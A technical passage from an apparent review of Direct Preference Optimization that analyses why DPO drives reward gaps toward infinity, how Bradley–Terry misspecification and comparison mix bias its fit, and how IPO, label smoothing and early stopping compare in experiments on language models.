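If every pair had so many labels that p̂ matched p*, and p* were strictly between 0 and 1 on every pair, training with the ordinary DPO loss could not make any gap infinite. A very large gap in either direction makes the minority's choices almost impossible under the model, which raises the loss. The loss on a pair is at least m|Δ|, where m is the smaller of p* and 1 − p*. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, at the reference policy, and training lowers it, so |Δ| stays below 0.69/(wm) for a pair that makes up a share w of the comparisons. With p* = 0.8 and only one pair in the data, this limit is 3.5, and the optimal gap is 1.39. The limit holds for any policy that fits the data better than the reference policy does, whether it is tabular or a language model.

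*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* goes further and claims in a proposition that DPO has a unique optimum for every set of preferences, including unanimous ones. The proof shows only that the loss is strictly convex, which rules out multiple optima but doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, e^(−Δ) is strictly convex but has no minimum. The limit on |Δ| completes the proof when people disagree on every pair, but no finite optimum exists when p* = 1.

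In an appendix, Azar and colleagues describe an experiment that adds labels while keeping DPO's loss. People are indifferent between all actions, so the best policy is the uniform reference policy. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 labels, DPO concentrated on a few actions that had only wins, and the probability of some losing actions fell to about e⁻⁵⁷. With 100 actions, DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy fell towards zero as the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,000, although IPO got there with a fraction of the labels. The choice model stayed the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the overfitting comes from scarce labels, even though Azar and colleagues attribute it to Bradley–Terry.

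### Correct against incorrect answers

More labels do not help with unanimous preferences, such as those between correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics. Such preferences may also be common when the annotator is an AI judge. If one judge labels all the data and always gives the same verdict on a pair, p* is 0 or 1 everywhere, and repeated labels add no information.

With unlimited labels, the infinite gap may not be a mistake. It predicts the labels exactly, since the model assigns 100% probability to a choice that annotators make 100% of the time, and none of it comes from sampling error.

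An infinite reward gap is harder to defend as an estimate of reward, because agreement does not measure how much better a response is. Everyone may prefer an essay to a copy with one spelling mistake, and sound medical advice to advice that would kill the patient. Bradley–Terry assigns an infinite gap in both cases, so DPO drives the probability of both the misspelt essay and the lethal advice to zero.

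Whether the resulting policy is bad depends on what the annotators agree about. Suppose a mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and annotators always prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one but split evenly between any two correct ones. DPO's fitted gap is then zero between any two correct solutions and infinite between a correct solution and an incorrect one. In the limit, a tabular policy never produces an incorrect solution and keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the correct ones. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding the incorrect solutions would give the same distribution.

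The KL divergence of this policy from the reference policy is finite, even though the gap is infinite. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. A finite gap could easily produce a worse policy. With a reward of 1 for correct solutions, 0 for incorrect ones and β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective is right only 23% of the time.

If a deterministic judge also ranks the correct solutions, for example by always choosing the shorter one, every gap becomes infinite and the policy collapses onto a single solution, even though the preference may hardly matter. If the judge wrongly rejects a good solution, the policy drops it whatever the value of β.

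### Preferences that no reward can represent

When all gaps are finite, they can still be wrong. Write f(a, b) for the log-odds that people prefer a to b. Under Bradley–Terry these are reward gaps, which add up to zero around any three responses:

f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a) = 0.

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. They also prove the converse, that Bradley–Terry holds if the curl is zero for every three responses. We can pick any response c as a baseline and let the reward of y be f(y, c). Zero curl then gives f(a, b) = f(a, c) − f(b, c), as Bradley–Terry requires.

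Their measure of how badly Bradley–Terry fails is the triangle-curl, the average of the squared curl over three independently drawn responses. The following table gives its value for three responses that are equally likely to enter a comparison. In every row, 80% of people prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, and only the preference between a and c changes.

| People who prefer a to c | Curl | DPO's prediction for a–b, b–c and a–c | Excess loss | Upper bound from the triangle-curl |
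|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0 | 80%, 80%, 94% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 72.5%, 72.5%, 87.5% | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 4.16 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The excess loss is the difference between DPO's lowest possible loss and the loss of a model that could set the gap on each pair separately. In the first row, Bradley–Terry holds and DPO recovers all three preferences. In the middle row, the preferences are consistent, since a majority ranks a above b above c, but they still break Bradley–Terry, which would require 94% of people to prefer a to c. DPO misses each of these preferences by about 7.5 percentage points, even with unlimited labels. In the last row, the preferences form a cycle.

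Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by the sum of three errors. The error from limited model capacity shrinks as the network that computes the scores grows. The finite-sample error shrinks with more comparisons, though a larger network can increase it. Structural misspecification adds the triangle-curl divided by 24. This term depends only on people's preferences, so neither a larger network nor more data changes it.

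The structural part is not necessarily the largest for realistic datasets. If scores range from −1 to 1 and there are 60,000 comparisons, one component of the finite-sample bound alone is 0.024 at 95% confidence, which is more than the 0.018 in the middle row. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller. The paper also proves a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, but only for preferences and predictions that stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

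All these results assume finite log-odds, which excludes unanimous preferences, a case Wills and colleagues leave to future work. The error they describe is therefore a bias. DPO settles at finite gaps that differ from the true ones, and β works as usual. The triangle-curl measures how far the preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but it does not explain why a gap would diverge.

A biased gap does not always change what the policy learns to favour. Wills and colleagues study the policy's accuracy, meaning how often it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. They prove that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the middle row, this bound is 15 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because DPO still ranks a above b and b above c.

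### How the mix of comparisons decides the error

When DPO cannot match every preference, how it compromises depends on the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting Bradley–Terry minimizes an average KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. If Bradley–Terry is true and the model can represent the rewards, all the divergences can be zero at once and the weights do not matter. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves the converse, that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling policy only if Bradley–Terry holds.

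In the middle row of the table, DPO's prediction for a against c can be close to 80%, if almost all comparisons are between a and c, or close to 94%, if almost none are, or anywhere in between. The cycle is more troubling because, if annotators rarely see a and c together, DPO predicts that 94% of people prefer a to c when 80% prefer c. Unlimited labels on every pair do not prevent this, because some pairs can remain much rarer than others as the dataset grows.

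Even with balanced sampling, DPO can rank the wrong response first. Suppose both responses in each comparison come independently from the same sampling policy μ. At DPO's optimum, the predicted average win rate of each response against μ equals its actual average win rate, according to the optimality condition in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The predicted win rate always rises with the reward, so DPO ranks responses by their actual average win rates. IPO uses the average win rate as its score, so the two methods always produce the same ranking of rewards on such data, whatever the preferences are.

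Suppose 55% of people prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c, and 99% prefer b to c. A majority then prefers a to either alternative. But if all three responses are equally common in the data, the average win rate is 53% for a and 65% for b, counting each response as tied with itself, so both DPO and IPO raise b the most. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed sampling policy makes IPO rank the majority's favourite first in every case. Replacing the logistic link with IPO's linear one keeps the gap finite on single labels but does not correct this bias.

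Pukdee and colleagues also show how a developer could make Bradley–Terry true by construction. If one generator writes all the preferred responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones, the resulting preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with the reward

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two generators assign to y. A developer might pair a strong model with a weak one in this way. The reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may not be what people value. It is finite only if both generators can produce the response. If the strong model wrote nothing but correct answers and the weak one nothing but incorrect answers, the data would be unanimous again and the gaps infinite.

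### A policy that cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes a tabular policy, and Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example of what can happen without one. There are three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the labels follow Bradley–Terry without limit on their number. The reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ:

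π(a₁) = e^θ/Z, π(a₂) = e^(−θ)/Z, π(a₃) = 1/Z, with Z = 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ).

The implied rewards of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are βθ, −βθ and 0, so a₃ always lies between the other two. The true reward of a₁ is the middle one, so no value of θ reproduces the true rewards, and the best fit again depends on how often each pair is compared. If most comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, the best fit has a positive θ, because people prefer a₁ to a₃. But a positive θ also makes a₂, the best response, less likely.

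The probabilities below are for β = 1. In the skewed dataset, 90% of the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, and each of the other pairs makes up 5%.

| Policy | a₁ (reward 1) | a₂ (reward 2) | a₃ (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, skewed comparisons | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal comparisons | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards, same parameter | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |
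| Tabular policy | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.58 |

On the skewed data, DPO halves the probability of the best response and ends with a lower average reward than the reference model it started from. RLHF with accurate rewards cannot lower the average reward in any policy class. It can always keep the reference policy, and any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must raise the average reward by more than its KL penalty.

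This failure occurs because DPO minimizes the error in predicting preferences on the recorded pairs. When the policy class is too small, the policy that does this best may not earn a high reward. None of the earlier diagnoses accounts for the failure. The choice model is correct, every gap is finite, the data cover all the responses, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues also assume that training finds the exact minimum, which rules out the optimizer as the cause.

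How much this matters for language models is less certain. The example has only one parameter for three pairs, whereas a large model has enough parameters to overfit single labels. With plentiful labels, the same parameters could let it match every recorded preference, so it would not have to fit one pair at the expense of another. But if the dataset covered more and more of the possible prompts and responses, the model would at some point be unable to fit every gap. A model can therefore be flexible enough to overfit a real dataset and still be too limited to represent the true reward everywhere. Gopalan and colleagues address this limit by adding auxiliary variables to the loss, which give the fit degrees of freedom that the policy lacks.

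### The four-action example

Azar and colleagues give an example with four actions and a uniform reference policy in which DPO and IPO select different actions as best, even though no preference is unanimous. They report that at a regularization strength of 0.1, IPO selects y₄, which beats every other action 75% of the time, whereas DPO selects y₁. They say y₁'s 0.99 probability of beating y₂ skews the DPO result in favour of y₁.

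The preferences in the paper do not produce this result if annotators compare all pairs equally often. In the table, each action's total includes half a win against itself. The last column gives the rewards that minimize DPO's population loss, shifted to average zero.

| Action | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ | Total | DPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 99% | 25% | 25% | 1.99 | −0.02 |
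| y₂ | 1% | – | 75% | 25% | 1.51 | −0.54 |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | – | 25% | 1.75 | −0.28 |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | – | 2.75 | 0.83 |

DPO ranks the actions by their totals, so it puts y₄ first by a wide margin. At β = 0.1, its optimal policy chooses y₄ more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 78% for IPO at τ = 0.1. Azar and colleagues also report that stronger regularization does not keep DPO near the reference policy in this example. On balanced data, stronger regularization should work, because all the gaps are finite. At β = 10, the probability of y₄ falls to 27%.

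Their general formula gives the same winner. If Ψ is the logit, an action's score is its average log-odds against the others. The log-odds add up to 3.30 for y₄ and 2.40 for y₁, so y₄ wins even though the 99% preference adds a lot to y₁'s total.

Small samples do not explain the disagreement either. If every pair has the same number of labels, DPO and IPO both rank the actions by recorded wins, so an unlucky sample would distort both rankings in the same way. If y₂ never beat y₁ in the sample, the total for y₁ would rise only from 1.99 to 2.00. Uneven sampling of actions also fails to explain the disagreement, as long as the two actions in each comparison are drawn independently from one policy, because both methods then rank actions by the same average win rates.

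An uneven mix of pairs could produce the reported result. If y₁ and y₂ were compared more than about 22 times as often as any other pair, DPO would rank y₁ first, while IPO would still rank y₄ first no matter how often y₁ and y₂ were compared. But Azar and colleagues mention no such imbalance and do not say how they sampled the pairs for this example. The discrepancy remains unexplained, so the example is weak evidence that maximizing log-odds changes which action ranks first.

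## What trained language models show

The infinite gaps described so far arise when a tabular policy is trained until the loss can fall no further. Developers train language models for a limited number of steps, and each step changes parameters that affect many responses. Both differences could keep the gaps moderate in practice.

### Stopping early and pooling labels

DPO runs are usually short. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets by training eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Seven of the models go through the data once during DPO, and one goes through it twice.

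When training makes a single pass over the data, each label is a fresh draw from the true preference p* that the model has not yet fit. On average, each update therefore follows the gradient of the population loss instead of the training-set loss. The population loss has a finite optimum whenever people disagree.

Shared parameters can also keep gaps finite by pooling labels. In the earlier example of five pairs that look identical to the model, the gap settles at ln 4 when 80% of the labels agree, even though each pair has only one label. A tabular policy cannot pool labels, and in a single pass it takes only one small step on each pair.

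Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse pooling in training that stops after a limited number of steps. In their model, the prompts form two clusters. The same two responses compete on every prompt, and which one is better depends only on the cluster. Im and Li then flip a random fraction of the labels. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the trained model still ranks nearly all new pairs correctly, up to a noise rate that approaches 50% as the number of samples N grows. The gap below 50% shrinks like √(log N / N). The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

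Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, which made two passes through the data, follow the same pattern. With all three losses, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high under more noise when the model's representations of the two clusters were further apart. The losses may not behave so similarly on other data, since *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports substantial differences in robustness to label noise among DPO, IPO and two other methods. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of the margin, and pooling can correct the sign while the margin is still far too large.

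### Quality can fall before any pair repeats

The 2024 paper on overoptimization by Rafailov and colleagues gives the most detailed record of training within one pass through the data. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate example summaries. They then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one pass through 92,000 comparisons, at one of seven values of β. At four points during the pass and again at the end, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

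Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy increased. Most of the weakly regularized runs peaked after about 25% of the data, or about 180 steps at their batch size of 128, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The learning rate increased gradually over the first 150 steps, so quality peaked soon after the learning rate reached its maximum. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with DPO and SLiC on another model, Gemma 2 2B, and another dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

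These results do not fit a simple account in which the model memorizes individual labels and then writes worse summaries. When quality began to fall, the model had seen only a quarter of the comparisons, each once. It had seen some posts more than once, however, because the dataset has several comparisons for each post. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, took one comparison per post from the same collection and obtained about 14,000, which implies six or seven comparisons per post. The model could therefore have learned something about individual posts during the first pass.

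The effect of model size is also evidence against memorization as the cause. A larger model can memorize more easily, but the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization than the 1B model, which moved furthest from the reference policy and whose performance declined almost immediately.

If the model were fitting quirks of its training labels, its loss on comparisons it wasn't trained on should rise as its summaries got worse. Rafailov and colleagues found little relationship between a model's win rate and either its DPO loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs. They found the same for SLiC. For IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together slightly, but only because larger models did better on both. A model can therefore keep predicting preferences about as well as before while its writing gets worse.

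One possible reason is that training amplifies simple features that many comparisons share. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a summary predicted log(π/π_ref), the amount by which training had raised its log-probability. Length was most predictive in the smaller models and the more strongly regularized runs. But when they penalized length in training the 2.8B model, quality still rose and then fell, so length cannot be the only feature responsible.

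The comparison between losses is harder to interpret. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed "little to no over-optimization". Azar and colleagues would predict this. SLiC, however, performed much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, has a finite optimum on a pair with one label. If DPO's lack of a finite optimum were the main problem, SLiC should have behaved more like IPO.

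The SLiC runs may not have reached the point where the hinge loss becomes flat. That happens when βh reaches 1, which at β = 0.01 requires a log-ratio margin h of 100, and a weakly regularized run could lose quality long before then. Under all three losses, β clearly affected the KL divergence at the end of the pass. The claim that β makes no difference applies to the limit of endless training, and these runs were far from that limit.

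### The same β or the same KL divergence

Tang and colleagues trained much longer and found less reason to prefer one loss over another. They also used a summarization task, and they measured quality with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For each of six losses, they tried a range of β values, trained for 20,000 steps and measured quality every 2,000 steps. On a dataset of 92,000 comparisons, 20,000 steps are more than one pass unless each batch contains fewer than five pairs.

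Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The curves for the six losses looked alike, peaking at a similar quality and a similar KL divergence. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses all push the gap on a single label towards infinity, but they reached about the same peak quality as the three losses with finite optima. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, and the losses generally performed similarly after tuning.

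The squared loss and its truncated version did best at a β of about 1, while most of the other losses did best nearer 10. Tang and colleagues' small-margin approximation predicts only a twofold difference between IPO and DPO, so the shapes of the losses at larger margins may explain some of the remaining difference. At the same large β, the two squared losses stayed closest to the reference policy, the hinge loss came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses moved furthest. At small β, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence.

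Rafailov and colleagues found an advantage for IPO and Tang and colleagues found a near-tie, but these results are compatible. At the same β, IPO usually stays closer to the reference policy, so it is less likely to pass the point where quality starts to fall, whereas the losses produce summaries of similar quality when compared at the same KL divergence. A developer who uses one default β for every loss therefore has a reason to choose IPO, but one who tunes both β and the stopping time can expect to gain little from switching.

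Rafailov and colleagues' own curve fits point the same way. They modelled the win rate as

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a and b are fitted constants. Earlier researchers had used this formula for RLHF with a separate reward model. It reaches its peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls beyond it. The formula fits the win rates of directly trained models well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d does about equally well. A method with a separate reward model and three methods without one therefore show the same general pattern, which is hard to attribute to anything specific to DPO.

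### Does the squared loss train better?

A more recent comparison clearly favours the squared loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the same summarization task and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic runs peaked at 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs stayed near their peak.

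The paper also reports the average log-ratio margin in the last training batch. The reward gaps below are calculated from these margins and the values of β that Agarwal and colleagues used.

| Loss | β | Log-ratio margin h | Reward gap βh | Curvature of the loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 7.3 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2 |

Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 7.3 means 99.93% of people prefer one response. Long training can therefore bring a real language model close to the extreme preferences of the theory. For this β, the squared loss has a target margin of 2, so its margins had not settled at their target either, but they were far smaller than those of the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the logistic run without the reference policy in the loss. The margin was almost the same, at 72.9, and quality collapsed again,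 so the reference policy had done little to restrain the model.

Their explanation relies on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. They compare the trained policy with a benchmark, the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair, and assume that the model can represent this benchmark. If the trained policy's population loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε and the curvature is c, the average squared error in the margins is at most 2ε/c. A coverage constant C limits how much larger this error can be on responses that the benchmark policy would write than on responses in the data. Together, these two limits bound the KL divergence between the benchmark policy and the trained one. The bound gets looser as the curvature falls and as the data cover the benchmark's responses less well.

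The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.16 at ln 4 and 0.00066 at 7.3. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. An excess loss of 0.001 limits the average squared error in the gaps to 0.001 for the squared loss, but only to about 3 for the logistic loss at a curvature of 0.00066. DPO can therefore come very close to its lowest loss while its gaps are still badly wrong.

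But low curvature does not explain how the gap became so large. If DPO had stopped at ln 4, its curvature would still be 0.16. The theorem also compares each trained policy with the benchmark for its own loss, so it cannot be used to rank the benchmarks. The benchmark for the squared loss recovers the true rewards only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap. Agarwal and colleagues consider this assumption less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

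The experiment compares the losses after the same number of steps, not at the same KL divergence, so it does not contradict Tang and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues tried β only at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, while Tang and colleagues went up to 100. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, the lowest value tried, so an even smaller β might have done better. The experiment does show that long training harms the squared loss less.

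This has not made IPO the better method on standard chatbot tests. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for models trained on UltraFeedback, taking the figures for existing methods from an earlier report. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

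| Training method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 20.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| SLiC | 24.1% | 18.9% | 26.9% | 26.2% |

IPO scores below DPO in every column, though only barely in one. On a further test, MT-Bench, IPO scores 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10 higher than DPO. A loss that restrains the policy can prevent useful change as well as harmful drift.

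Lee and colleagues also improved on DPO while keeping the logistic loss and the labels. Their method adjusts β separately for each pair during training. On Gemma 2 2B, its best win rate was higher than DPO's. It also did better than TR-DPO, a variant of DPO that updates the reference policy during training, at the same KL divergence. The curve of quality against KL divergence can therefore differ between methods, even though Tang and colleagues' six losses hardly changed it.

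Another test, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), replaced DPO with SimPO, which keeps the logistic loss but drops the reference policy and requires a fixed margin between the two responses. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks after DPO and 62.4 after a tuned SimPO run on pairs from the same source. Before preference training, the model scored about 5 points lower than it did after SimPO, so preference training affected the score much more than the choice between these two losses.

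### Overconfidence on tied pairs

Tied pairs offer a more direct check on the gaps. If two responses are equally good, the true preference is about 50% and the gap should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, to translate Chinese into English. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the one with the slightly higher score was still labelled as preferred.

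They used ordinary DPO to train one set of models on clear pairs only and another on both kinds. The table gives the mean reward gap on held-out pairs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Training pairs | β | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 0.1 | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear only | 1 | 10.0 ± 11.1 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| Clear and tied | 0.1 | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
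| Clear and tied | 1 | 2.5 ± 3.3 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |

When the model was trained on clear pairs only, its average gap on tied pairs was close to zero, but only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. Most predicted preferences were near 0% or 100%. If the gaps followed a normal distribution with the mean and spread in the first row, the model would give one response a more than 99% chance of winning in about 73% of tied pairs.

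Adding tied pairs to the training data moved the predictions towards 50%. The choice model and the loss stayed the same, and each pair still had one label. A tabular policy would have widened the gaps on the tied pairs as readily as on the clear ones, but in the language model the gaps on the tied training pairs hardly grew. The labels on tied pairs depended on tiny differences in score, so they probably conflicted across pairs that the model represented similarly. This is strong evidence that pooling can keep gaps small without repeated labels.

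The selection of pairs therefore also contributes to overconfidence, because a model that trains only on pairs with a clear winner sees no examples of near ties. Such selection is common. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 chose strongly ordered pairs for DPO. There is a good reason to do this, since the models trained only on clear pairs produced the best translations. Adding tied pairs kept the policy closer to the reference policy but made the translations worse, so a model can be the better translator even when it is badly overconfident about ties.

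In the same table, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased the average gap on clear pairs only from 8.2 to 10.0. Since h = Δ/β, the average log-ratio margin fell from 82 to 10. Because training ended at a finite gap, the larger β kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as the theory predicts.

Chen and colleagues also replaced Bradley–Terry with two older choice models that give ties their own probability. With these models, adding tied pairs no longer harmed the translations, and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy than after DPO on clear pairs. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the choice model, because the new losses also used an extra label that marked each tied pair as a tie, whereas DPO had to treat one translation as the winner.

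### What happens on later passes

Tests from 2025 and 2026 help separate the effects of new and repeated comparisons. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback for one or two passes. The second pass lowered DPO's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 71.2% to 68.4%, and its score on RewardBench, another test of ranking, from 75.5 to 73.3. Three variants of DPO that require a minimum gap between the responses also lost accuracy on both tests. We would expect this if the model starts fitting individual labels once they repeat.

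Response quality, measured as the win rate under a separate reward model, rose after the second pass for two of the three variants and fell for the third. As in the Pythia experiments, the models' ability to write responses did not follow the same pattern as their ability to rank them.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that, for every base model in the study, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose during the first few passes and then dropped significantly. The decline came much later than in the weakly regularized Pythia runs. The paper concludes that early stopping is not an effective remedy. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the developer has to find the peak.

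In *LLMAdBench* (2026), five passes over the training data caused no collapse. Qwen3-8B learned to predict which of two versions of an answer containing advertising people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. In one of two conditions, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 36.5% before training to 46.6% after one pass and 54.4% after two, and then stayed between 55% and 56%. Every prompt in this task has the same few possible verdicts, so what the model learns from the label on one prompt can easily apply to others, whereas free-text responses overlap much less.

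Developers who train for several passes often save checkpoints at intervals and keep the best one. For its DPO runs on Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) allows three passes through 1,000 pairs or fewer and selects the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. This should avoid checkpoints that have begun to memorize labels, but it is less likely to avoid those whose writing quality has declined, because loss and win rate were only weakly related in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

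### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the cause of DPO's overfitting. Tests with different losses still use one label per pair, and they change both how fast the policy moves and where it would stop. Tests with more passes over the data repeat the same labels. Chen and colleagues changed which pairs the model saw, but not how many people judged each pair.

More comparisons would help only slowly, even if every label were right. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified problem in which a policy chooses among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the policy learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, its average gain in reward is at most

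s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } ),

where q is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful K by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The limit is the same for error-free labels and for labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies to any way of learning from the comparisons.

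Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They did not train any models with DPO, and their pairs did not overlap, so the results do not show whether a developer should buy more pairs or more labels for each pair.

An experiment on that question would keep the pairs, the loss and the number of steps fixed and vary only the number of votes per pair. Most public datasets do not have enough votes for this. A dataset may have several independent judgements for only a small subset of its pairs, as does one of the four in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

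Suitable data exist. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes from four datasets into preference shares, though it uses them to train reward models. In one of the datasets, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. A developer could train the same language model with DPO on one, three or all ten votes per pair, and repeat each run with a different link function. If single labels cause the large gaps, the gaps should shrink under either link function as votes are added. If the gaps stay large on pairs where the votes are split, sampling error in the labels cannot be the main cause. Measuring the KL divergence and the quality of new responses in the same runs would show whether smaller gaps lead to better text.

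## What each remedy repairs

One pair is enough to test most of the proposed remedies. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y to y′, the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, and the dataset has one label for the pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, but DPO pushes the gap to plus or minus infinity, depending on the label.

A remedy could make this gap finite, bring the predicted preference closer to 80%, or stop probability from moving to responses that no annotator compared. Most remedies do only one of these.

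### IPO bounds the error

IPO's loss on this pair is lowest at a margin of 0.5/τ if the label favours y, and at −0.5/τ if it favours y′. With unlimited labels, the loss would be

0.8 · (h − 1/(2τ))² + 0.2 · (h + 1/(2τ))²,

which is lowest at h = 0.3/τ. A label for y therefore makes the margin 0.2/τ too high, and a label for y′ makes it 0.8/τ too low. The first error is four times as common and a quarter of the size, so the errors average to zero.

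The table shows how often the resulting policy chooses y over y′.

| τ | Label favours y | Label favours y′ | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |

IPO removes the infinite gap but still fits the noise in the label. Its errors average to zero, which helps a model that pools many similar pairs, but a tabular policy keeps a separate error on every pair. The margin from one label has a standard deviation of 0.4/τ, which is larger than the 0.3/τ it estimates. Raising τ shrinks both numbers in the same proportion, so it limits how far a wrong label can move the policy but does not make the label more informative.

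### Label smoothing has the same optima

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit its use in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, who called it conservative DPO. For a smoothing rate ε below one half, the loss on a pair whose label favours y is

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Label smoothing changes the target preference in DPO's loss from 1 to 1 − ε. The slope of the loss with respect to the implicit reward gap Δ is then σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 at ε = 0.1. This optimal gap is finite even though the Bradley–Terry model and the labels in the data stay the same.

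Modelling the annotators' mistakes still leaves the gap infinite, as in the earlier example of careless annotators. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood under a model with mistakes at rate ε. This bound is lowest at a finite gap, whereas the negative log-likelihood itself keeps falling as the gap grows.

On disjoint pairs with one label each, label smoothing and IPO have exactly the same optimal policies if

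1/(2τ) = ln((1 − ε)/ε) / β.

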